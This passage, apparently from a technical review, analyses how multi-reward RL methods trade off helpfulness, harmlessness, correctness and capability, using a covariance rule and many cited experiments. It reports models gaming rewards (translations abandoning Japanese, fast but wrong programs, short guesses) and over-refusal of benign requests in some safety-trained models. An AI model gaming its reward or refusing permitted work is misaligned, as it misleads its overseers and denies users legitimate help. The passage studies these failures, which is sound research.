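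Several published figures that seem to measure the conflict directly are not about one policy's answers. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well reward models judge answers to real users' prompts. It ranked the top ten reward models once by how well they judged helpfulness and once by how well they judged harmlessness. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.57, from which the paper concluded that a reward model can hardly be good at judging both.

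With only ten models, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Selecting the top ten also favours a negative correlation, because a model that judges one value poorly can reach the top ten only by judging the other well. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, those that judge helpfulness pairs more accurately also tend to judge harmlessness pairs more accurately, with a correlation of about +0.70.

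Neither figure shows whether helpful answers tend to be harmful. The correlation of −0.57 describes how skilled the judges are at assessing each value, but the covariance rule concerns how the two scores vary together across answers. A perfect judge of both values would come first in both rankings, yet its helpfulness and harmlessness scores could still be exact opposites on a set of dangerous requests.

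Preference datasets give better evidence because each pair compares two answers to the same prompt. This avoids pooling benign and dangerous requests, which made the two values look aligned. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) reports that in more than 50% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless, and calls this a strong conflict. But if the two labels were unrelated, about half of the pairs would conflict anyway, so a share slightly above 50% would mean only a weak negative relation. The prompts in BeaverTails are also mostly sensitive, so the share would probably be different for a chatbot's everyday traffic.

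*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found conflicts in 50–60% of the pairs that its method chose from PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset. The method tends to choose conflicting pairs, so this isn't the rate for the whole dataset.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) measured the relation between safety and helpfulness scores in the training data and then looked at the outcome of training. The models were agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. One task was to free disk space without deleting important files. Plaut had 27 models attempt 144 simulated tasks, and two evaluator models scored every attempt for safety and helpfulness. The two scores were almost unrelated in the resulting training data, with an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.01.

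Plaut then trained four open models with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Some runs trained for safety, some for helpfulness, some for one after the other and some for both at once. Across all these versions, average safety and average helpfulness were negatively correlated, with an R² of 0.77. Models trained for both at once fell on the same downward line. Still, about 84% of the gain from safety training remained after later helpfulness training.

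The R² of 0.01 would have given a developer false reassurance. But Plaut hadn't measured the covariance that the rule requires, since the attempts came from many models and tasks. Even an R² of 0.01 allows a correlation of −0.1, which is enough for a noticeable loss. The trained models may also have differed mainly in how strongly they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, a habit that all the open models in the study shared. If training mainly makes this habit stronger or weaker, the models' averages will fall on a line even when individual attempts are widely scattered.

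Some attempts in the data scored well on both values, for example by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. But none of the training runs clearly improved both. One possible reason is that these attempts came from other models, and the models in training rarely behaved that way.

### Training that improves both values

Other experiments have improved helpfulness and harmlessness together. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train one copy of a model to prefer the more helpful answers and another to prefer the less helpful ones. They subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's to get a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and made one for harmlessness in the same way. The *cosine similarity* of the two vectors, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same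 direction, was between 0.34 and 0.40 in three models.

When they added both vectors to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its average helpfulness score rose from 0.25 to 1.39 and its harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59. Varying the strength of each vector produced only mild trade-offs. The positive similarity suggests that helpful and harmless answers in the data shared some features, but it compares changes in weights, so it isn't an estimate of the covariance between scores.

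Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using PPO instead of DPO. The PPO version scored higher on both helpfulness (2.47 versus 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93 versus 3.25), but it refused 70% of benign questions, compared with 10% for the DPO version. Anyone who looked only at the two scores would have chosen the PPO version. To catch this problem, a developer would also have to track willingness to answer harmless questions as a third value.

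*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes a separate update for each value, then shifts the weighted sum of these updates towards a direction that improves both. On BeaverTails, the method achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than two simpler methods, although its harmlessness score was slightly lower when harmlessness was given most of the weight. Such gains are compatible with a negative covariance between the two scores. When the trained reward includes both, each score's positive covariance with itself can outweigh the negative covariance between them.

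OpenAI changed the answers and the scoring rules as well as the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse depending on the apparent intent of the request, which made their behavior brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording suggested bad intent.

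The new training begins with example answers of three kinds: a direct answer, safe general guidance without operational details, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from serving the user's underlying goals in some other way, for example through safe alternatives.

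The covariance rule helps explain why the example answers matter. If safety is either 0 or 1 and a share q of the policy's answers is safe, the covariance between this reward and safety is

q × (1 − q) × average helpfulness of the safe answers,

which is never negative. Gentle training on the product therefore shouldn't reduce safety. The effect on helpfulness depends on the available answers. Take the two policies from the Wi-Fi example, divide the broad helpfulness scores by 10, and count both kinds of refusal as fully safe. For the policy that gives only full instructions or bare refusals, the reward's covariance with helpfulness is −0.02, so training would make it less helpful. For the policy that often explains and offers alternatives, the covariance is +0.04, and training would make it more helpful. Reinforcement learning can easily strengthen answers of this kind once the policy already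 gives them fairly often.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and *dual-use*, meaning the request could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety improved on the dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on the others. Helpfulness rose on all three, by more than one point on a four-point scale for the malicious prompts.

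These helpfulness scores cover only the answers the grader considered safe. They show that safe answers became more useful, but the average over all answers could have changed differently. A separate test with human reviewers didn't have this limitation. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that is moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

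### The missing test

None of these studies measured the covariance between helpfulness and harmlessness on a policy's own answers before training and then checked whether it predicted the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) plots the helpfulness and harm of individual answers, but the answers come from policies that were already trained. *Which Preferences to Train On?* comes closer because it reports the agreement between reward models before training alongside the trade-offs that appear afterwards, but its summarization results concern summary quality and faithfulness.

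Some evidence suggests that such a forecast could work. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as the formula in standard units predicts. That result concerns the trained reward, and it is still unknown whether harmlessness would follow its own forecast. To find out, researchers could measure the covariance between a policy's helpfulness and harmlessness rewards separately for ordinary questions, dangerous requests and harmless questions that look dangerous, then train the policy for helpfulness alone. The rule would predict a loss of harmlessness mainly on the dangerous requests, and almost none if the policy already refuses nearly all of them.

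## What happens when several rewards are trained at once?

A developer who worries that training for helpfulness will erode harmlessness can add a harmlessness score to the reward and train on the sum. This often works, but a value can fall even when the reward includes it, as accuracy did in most of Lu and Jiang's runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### When a rewarded value falls anyway

Suppose the trained reward is a weighted sum of several rewards. By the covariance rule, gentle training changes the average of reward i by about β times its covariance with that sum, which equals

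weight of i × Var(reward i) + sum over the other rewards j of weight of j × Cov(reward i, reward j).

The first term is never negative, so including reward i in training does not lower it through this term. The second term is negative if reward i conflicts with the other rewards. To first order, reward i falls when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

Suppose two rewards have weights of 1, standard deviations of 1 and 5, and a correlation of −0.3. Their covariance is −0.3 × 1 × 5 = −1.5. The first reward's covariance with the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the first reward falls, while the second's is 25 − 1.5 = 23.5, so the second reward rises. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the formula in standard units gives a fall of 0.21 standard deviations for the first reward and a rise of 1.96 for the second. Training on the second reward alone would have lowered the first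 by 0.6 standard deviations, so including the first reward prevents about two thirds of the loss.

The problem can't be seen in the total reward. The weighted covariances always add up to the variance of the total, here 23, so gentle training raises the total even when one of the rewards in it falls.

With two equally weighted rewards, the one that varies less falls if the correlation is below

−(smaller standard deviation) / (larger standard deviation),

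which is −0.2 in this example. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation moves this threshold to −1, which no correlation can go below. The first reward's covariance with the new sum is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7, and so is the second's. At 2 nats, both now rise by 1.18 standard deviations. The second reward gains less than before, which is the price of protecting the first.

Equal scales don't give the same guarantee for three or more rewards. If three rewards each have variance 1, and one has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, its covariance with the sum of all three is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

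### How GRPO favours rewards that vary more

Standard GRPO adds up the rewards and then divides the sum by its standard deviation. This puts the total on a common scale but leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged, so the reward with the largest spread dominates. That spread often depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Ichihara and colleagues designed MO-GRPO to remove this dependence. It divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group of answers to a prompt, then adds the results. They compared the two methods on English-to-Japanese translation, using one reward for translation quality (BLEURT, a learned score) and one for readability.

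| Model | Quality: before, GRPO, MO-GRPO | Readability: before, GRPO, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.86, 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.65, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.67 |
| Llama | 0.65, 0.60, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.90, 0.69 |

Under GRPO, quality fell for all three models, although it was half of the reward. In the most extreme case, Llama avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. One of its "translations" was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which judged quality and readability together, preferred the GRPO version of Llama to the original 35.6% of the time and the MO-GRPO version to the original 68.8% of the time. But a lower quality score didn't always mean a worse translation overall, since the judge preferred Sarashina's GRPO version to the original 66% of the time.

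The erosion also depended on a flaw in the readability score. When Llama translated into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of answers in other languages from 14.7% to 68.7%, and quality fell from 0.69 to 0.62. After Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for answers that weren't in Chinese, GRPO reduced that share to 1.2%, and quality rose slightly to 0.70. The penalty gives low readability scores to answers that are also bad translations, so it should make the covariance between the two rewards less negative.

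These results fit the condition for erosion. In the Sarashina runs, readability varied more than quality throughout GRPO training, and the two rewards were negatively correlated. But nobody used the variances to forecast the outcome, so they explain it only in hindsight. The published correlation also comes from the MO-GRPO run, where quality improved, not from the run where it fell. Another experiment suggests that measurements made in advance can be useful. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and variance on older translation data and kept these values fixed during training, which also prevented the collapse.

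When two rewards conflict strongly, scaling them equally can mean that training barely changes either one. If two rewards are scaled to unit variance and have a correlation of −0.9, each has a covariance of only 0.1 with their sum. Ichihara and colleagues saw something similar when they paired a general reward model that tends to prefer longer answers with a reward for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised the general reward and lowered the length reward, while MO-GRPO left both close to their starting values. They consider this the right outcome if both rewards matter equally, but note that equal weights can be a poor choice when one reward concerns safety and the other style.

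### Three later methods and what they do with correlation

Like MO-GRPO, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scales each reward separately, but it then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch. The paper's reason for scaling rewards separately is that GRPO loses information. Suppose a prompt has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives them the same advantages if the second answer earns both rewards. With GDPO, the advantages before batch rescaling are twice as large in the second case as in the first. GDPO doesn't change the correlation between the rewards, so positively correlated rewards still reinforce each other and negatively correlated ones still partly cancel.

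Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) also scale each reward separately in *DVAO*, but then multiply each scaled reward by a weight proportional to the original reward's standard deviation. They argue that a reward with a larger spread carries a stronger learning signal. The multiplication cancels the scaling, leaving GRPO's centred sum with a different divisor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sum, while DVAO divides by the sum of the standard deviations, which is larger unless all the rewards are perfectly correlated. Conflict between rewards therefore makes DVAO's steps smaller than GRPO's without changing their direction for a given prompt.

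CorrGRPO also keeps the same centred sum, but divides it by the square root of the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix, including the 1 for each reward's correlation with itself. Hu and colleagues prove that this division changes only the size of each prompt's update relative to other prompts, not its direction.

The table applies these methods to the rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 and a correlation of −0.3. It shows the first-order change in each reward when β = 1, measured in that reward's standard deviations. The approximation is not accurate for changes this large, but the signs and ratios are informative. The GDPO calculation assumes that every prompt has the same variances and correlation.

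| Method | Divisor | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.80 for the sum | −0.10 | +0.98 |
| DVAO | 6 for the sum | −0.08 | +0.78 |
| CorrGRPO | 1.18 for the sum | −0.42 | +3.97 |
| MO-GRPO | 1 and 5 for the separate rewards | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| GDPO | 1 and 5, then 1.18 for the sum | +0.59 | +0.59 |

In this example, only the methods that scale each reward separately stop the first reward from falling. CorrGRPO makes it fall four times faster.

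Step sizes can still matter a lot. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to complete tasks with software tools while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output, with equal rewards for utility and security. In the training environment, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack rose from 38% to 90% with GRPO and to 86% with CorrGRPO. On a different benchmark, the same measure fell from 65% to 30% with GRPO but only to 60% with CorrGRPO. The signs of the covariances can't explain this difference, because the two methods push in the same direction for the same policy and prompt. The difference must come from how much weight each method gives each prompt and how the policy then develops.

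### Why equal scales don't always protect a value

According to the condition, two equally weighted rewards on equal scales can't fall. Real training has violated this more than once.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered, more fully with GDPO. After similar training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the difficult AIME competition fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO, while its accuracy on easier tests stayed about the same or improved slightly. Before training, 71% of the model's AIME answers had exceeded the length limit, so meeting it required the largest change there.

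Jiang and colleagues report a larger loss. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 25.8% accuracy on five mathematics tests before training and 13.4% after GDPO training with rewards for accuracy and length. Scaling the rewards separately without GDPO's final rescaling raised accuracy to 38.8%, nearly the same as GRPO on the summed reward (39.0%), and DVAO reached 42.2%. The final rescaling divides all advantages in a batch by the same number, so it can't change the sign of any covariance. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from overly large steps. The two groups also disagree about whether GDPO is better than GRPO, and each reports better results for its own method.

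A simple model in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason besides unstable training. In one version, a policy can give three kinds of answer. A short guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time. A worked solution is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. The third kind earns nothing. The total reward therefore averages 1.10 for a guess and 1.01 for a worked solution.

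Now suppose only guesses and worked solutions remain, in equal numbers. Across individual answers, the covariance between correctness and the summed reward is +0.07, because within each kind, correct answers earn more than wrong ones. Between the averages of the two kinds, the covariance is −0.02, because guesses earn more on average but are correct less often. Training would improve correctness if the model could learn to favor correct answers within each kind, but if it can only change how common each kind is, it produces more guesses and correctness falls. In a real model, a reward's own variance therefore protects it only as far as the model can learn what distinguishes high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones.

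Li and colleagues prove that if the combined reward treats correctness and brevity alike, GRPO training in this model ends with the short guess, whatever share of the answers each type makes up at the start. When half of the answers initially earn nothing and only 5% are guesses, worked solutions first become more common because they replace the answers that earn nothing. The guesses take over later. A prediction based on an early measurement would therefore get the initial rise in correctness right but miss the later fall.

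They found the same failure in language models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B to write programs, with one reward for passing all tests and another for running in under 60 milliseconds. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts passed.

| Training | At least one of four programs passes |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Correctness alone | 59.3% |
| Sum of both rewards (GRPO) | 35.0% |
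| Both rewards scaled separately (MO-GRPO) | 37.2% |
| Speed rewarded only if the program is correct | 59.5% |

Many programs are both fast and correct, so the two rewards were compatible in principle. But the models trained on both rewards learned to write fast programs that were wrong.

Lowering the weight of the easier reward doesn't reliably prevent it from dominating training. If none of the answers to a hard prompt is correct, only the easier reward varies among them. GRPO then divides by that reward's standard deviation, which cancels its weight. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a deliberately flawed second reward for negative final answers in mathematics. On Qwen3-1.7B, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to nearly 100% negative answers, and smaller weights only delayed this. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 prevented the flawed reward from taking over. Liu and colleagues found that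 reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the length limit.

A better remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to give the second reward only to answers that earn the first. The covariance between such a reward and correctness is never negative, as with OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety. Liu and colleagues tried this with the length reward on DeepSeek-R1-7B, whose AIME accuracy was 55.4% before training. GDPO lowered it to 53.1% with the ordinary length reward but raised it to 57.7% with the conditional one. However, 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit with the conditional reward, compared with 0.2% with the ordinary one. The developer also has to decide which value comes first, and there may be no agreed order for values such as honesty and kindness.

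### When correcting for correlation erodes a value

Positively correlated rewards cause a different problem, because adding them counts the part they share twice. If each reward is scaled to unit variance, its covariance with the weighted sum is its own weight plus each other reward's weight multiplied by their correlation. Giving a reward a small weight can therefore do little to slow its rise. For example, if accuracy has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.3 and their correlation is 0.98, the format reward's covariance with the sum is 0.3 + 0.98 = 1.28.

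WAS-PO removes the overlap by *whitening* the scaled rewards, which converts them into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the original rewards. It then applies the chosen weights to these components. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer intends the weights to do. Olaleye and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to maximize the weighted sum of the original rewards has no reason to correct for correlation.

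For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, whitening amounts to giving the second reward the weight

½ × [(a + b) / √(1 + ρ) − (a − b) / √(1 − ρ)],

where ρ is their correlation. As ρ approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit. Olaleye and colleagues prove that the weight becomes negative exactly when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

If two rewards have weights of 1 and 0.3, the smaller weight becomes negative when their correlation exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01. With equal weights, the threshold is 1, so neither weight changes sign.

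They observed the effect when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics with these weights. The accuracy reward required a correct answer, and the format reward required a correct answer in the requested form. Nearly all correct answers had that form at first, so the two rewards initially had a correlation of about 0.98. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising. Correcting for correlation had eroded a value that the developers meant to encourage, whereas both rewards rose with GDPO.

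The covariance rule would have failed to predict this at step 10, because a negative weight doesn't imply a negative covariance. The format reward's covariance with the whitened sum was −2.01 + 0.98 × 2.94 = +0.87, which predicts a rise. The figures imply that about 67% of answers were correct and in the right form, 32% were wrong, and only 1% were correct but in another form. Correct answers in the right form scored higher than wrong answers, which made the covariance positive. But correct answers in another form scored highest, so their share could grow fastest. If the weights and scales had stayed as they were at step 10, the covariance would have turned negative once about a third of the answers without the required form were correct. As in the model with guesses and worked solutions, a forecast from a single early measurement fails because a rare kind of answer later becomes common.

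A negative weight isn't always harmful. In runs that taught the same model to call software tools, with three or four rewards, WAS-PO gave the length reward a negative weight on average, but no reward collapsed. Olaleye and colleagues think this is because the length reward could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that qualified for it, so the policy had little to gain from lowering it. In the mathematics run, by contrast, the policy could give up the format reward entirely without losing accuracy.

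Those tool-calling runs don't show a clear benefit from whitening either. WAS-PO achieved about 4% more training reward than GDPO, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower with three rewards and about 3 percentage points lower with four. The two methods also scale rewards differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of whitening.

### How far to push each reward

Pushing every reward in the sum as high as possible may do harm, because each reward is imperfect. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this with GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged the results by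 an average of other measures of the text's quality and diversity.

When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score first rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the turning point its *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, which they attribute to the correlation between the rewards. Training aimed at this joint pair achieved a better evaluation score than training aimed at the separate points or at targets 10% higher or lower.

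Correlation is a plausible explanation, since training on one of two positively correlated rewards also raises the other, so both may reach harmful levels sooner. But Moskovitz and colleagues never varied the correlation while keeping everything else the same. The best pair could also differ from the separate points because the evaluation score depends on the two rewards in combination. The experiment shows that developers should look for safe levels of both rewards together, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate them from a covariance.

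Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original while holding each reward at its target. It adjusts each reward's weight during training, and the weight can become negative if the reward overshoots its target. In that case the reward is meant to fall, so a developer who wants to use covariance as a warning must first decide whether a higher score is still better.

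Such targets don't always protect a harder reward from an easier one. Li and colleagues adapted the constrained approach to mathematics, with rewards for correctness and for answers under 200 tokens. Qwen3-4B ended up giving nine-token answers without any working. It got at least one of four attempts right on 22.2% of problems, compared with 63.4% after training for correctness alone.

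## Can covariance explain the alignment tax?

Training a model for a value such as harmlessness can damage abilities that seem unrelated to it, such as solving mathematics problems. The *alignment tax* is the capability, or other desired performance, that a model loses when developers train it to be aligned. On a given test, it equals the score before alignment minus the score afterwards, so a negative tax is a gain. Covariance can explain only part of this tax, because some losses occur on prompts that training never uses, and others involve how much a model's answers vary, which can't be measured by scoring a single answer.

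### From a prompt to a trained model

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) discussed the concern that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones. To align their models, they placed fourteen example conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request, without changing the weights. On two tests of Python programming, small models did worse with this prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. Reward covariance can't explain these results, because the intervention involved no training. The long prompt probably confused the small models.

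OpenAI made InstructGPT by applying RLHF to GPT-3, using requests from its customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that this training caused an alignment tax. The model became worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. OpenAI then combined each PPO update with an update that made ordinary pretraining text more probable. This reduced the declines on every test and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, although it still trailed on the others. Human raters liked its answers as much as before.

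Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, during RLHF. They repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF was the best simple remedy. For a given reward, it preserved more ability than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping and penalties on changes to the weights. Mixing in old pretraining text, up to four times as much as the RLHF data, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. Even that amount was only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

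### Selection, spillover and narrowing

A tax can arise in three ways, which call for different measurements.

- *Selection*: on the training prompts, the answers with the highest reward tend to be worse in some other respect. Reward covariance measures this.
- *Spillover*: training changes weights that the model also uses for other requests, so its performance changes on prompts absent from training. Covariance on the training prompts can't reveal this.
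- *Narrowing*: the model's answers become less varied, or its confidence stops matching its accuracy, even if the average answer is no worse.

InstructGPT's hedging is a likely case of selection. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. A developer who had already thought to check directness could have tested this before training by scoring sampled answers to easy questions for directness and measuring whether those scores had a negative covariance with reward.

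InstructGPT's losses in reading comprehension look more like spillover. Only 2.6% of the customers' prompts asked for answers from a supplied text. Adding the right amount of pretraining text to the training eliminated the losses on SQuAD and DROP and lowered the reward only slightly, so the high reward didn't depend on poor reading comprehension. A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward much more and never fully restored either score. One reason may be that the penalty limited changes to the policy only on the customers' prompts. A covariance measured on those prompts would have been unlikely to predict the losses, since so few of the answers could be scored for reading comprehension.

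The losses in OpenLLaMA-3B are harder to attribute to either selection or spillover. Its training prompts came from Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, so a covariance measured on them before training could hardly have included translation. Weight averaging recovered some of the lost ability but also lowered the reward somewhat, which is compatible with both explanations. A developer can distinguish the two by testing the same ability on training prompts and on other prompts, since a loss that appears only on the other prompts must be spillover.

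### Reasoning lost to safety training

The largest losses in recent work come from safety training of *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, to imitate answers to 1,000 harmful questions in five passes. One version used SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning about each question, and the other used DirectRefusal, which puts the same short thought before every refusal.

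| Model | Harmful answers | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. This loss is spillover, because the safety data contained no mathematics problems. The covariance rule also doesn't apply to training on fixed examples. Even if a developer had sampled answers to mathematics problems and scored them for harmlessness and correctness, almost all would have been harmless. The covariance would have been close to zero, and the forecast would have been no change.

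The loss in reasoning also varies between models, and it doesn't always come with a gain in safety. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point and became somewhat safer. SafeChain's answers came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that examples do less damage when they resemble a model's own output. The short reasoning in DirectRefusal may also have taught s1.1-32B to reason less on every task. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

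### Testing for interference between gradients

If spillover comes from shared weights, removing the conflicting part of each update should reduce it. The *gradient* of a score is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that score fastest. A small step along the safety gradient changes reasoning performance by about

step size × (safety gradient · reasoning gradient),

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, derive the per-step safety tax from this product. When it is negative, they add just enough of the reasoning gradient to the safety gradient to bring the product to zero. Take a model with two weights, a safety gradient of (3, 1) and a reasoning gradient of (−1, 2). The product is −3 + 2 = −1, so the safety step harms reasoning. Changing the safety gradient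 to (2.8, 1.4) makes the product zero, and the step still improves safety almost as fast.

A related method gives the clearest evidence of interference. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 safety examples with DPO. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 67.3% to 41.2%. When they repeated the training but removed from every safety update the directions that mattered for a small set of general examples, the score fell only to 63.8%.

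Part of that recovery came from the model learning less about safety. On StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, ordinary DPO raised the score from 56.6 to 97.7, while the modified version raised it to 85.9. The modification therefore kept about 71% of the safety gain while avoiding about 87% of the loss in instruction following. Mixing in general examples preserved the IFEval score equally well but raised StrongReject only to 57.3, which shows that a model can easily avoid the tax by learning little about safety.

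The protection was also fairly specific. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO cut the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. The score was 3.2% when the protected directions came from data about truthfulness, but only 1.9% when they came from data about helpfulness. These results support spillover as a major cause, though the researchers stress that data quality, badly set refusals and optimizer settings can contribute too. Selection may also have contributed if the safer answers in the training pairs followed instructions less closely. Measuring the covariance between safety and instruction-following on the safety prompts could have tested for this, but not shown how much of the effect would carry over to IFEval.

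### When the tax is small or negative

Later results contradict *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. The next table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge for three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, as reported in *SAVeR²*. STAR-1 is a dataset of safe answers for models to imitate, and the GRPO runs used a single reward for safety.

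| Model size | Before | STAR-1 | GRPO for safety | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

With SAVeR², two of the three models improved and the third lost less than a point. But the method also trains on mathematics and programming, so its advantage doesn't come from the gradient correction alone. Removing either the correction or the extra data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 93.1% to 90.6%.

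These averages also miss refusals of harmless requests. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of harmless requests on average across three tests. After SAVeR² training, it refused 48% when the training data left out harmless prompts that look dangerous, and 22% when the data included them. In the first case, the refusals spilled over from dangerous requests to harmless ones. Once training includes the harmless prompts, covariance becomes informative about them, because a developer can check whether the reward for those prompts favours refusals over useful answers.

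Other kinds of safety training have produced similarly small taxes. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) safety-tuned four models and reports changes between −3.7 and +3.0 points on four general benchmarks. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to improve alignment through the pretraining data and found an average loss of 2 to 4 points, though a different data order may explain part of it. We can't tell whether covariance would have predicted these changes, because neither paper reports rewards for a policy's own answers.

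The training method seems to matter a great deal. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on tasks such as mathematics. This wasn't alignment training, but it shows how much each method damages other abilities. The two methods raised scores on the MATH benchmark by similar amounts but had very different effects on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

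| Model | ARC-Challenge before | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.9% | 42.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.5% | 42.7% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 53.2% | 83.8% |

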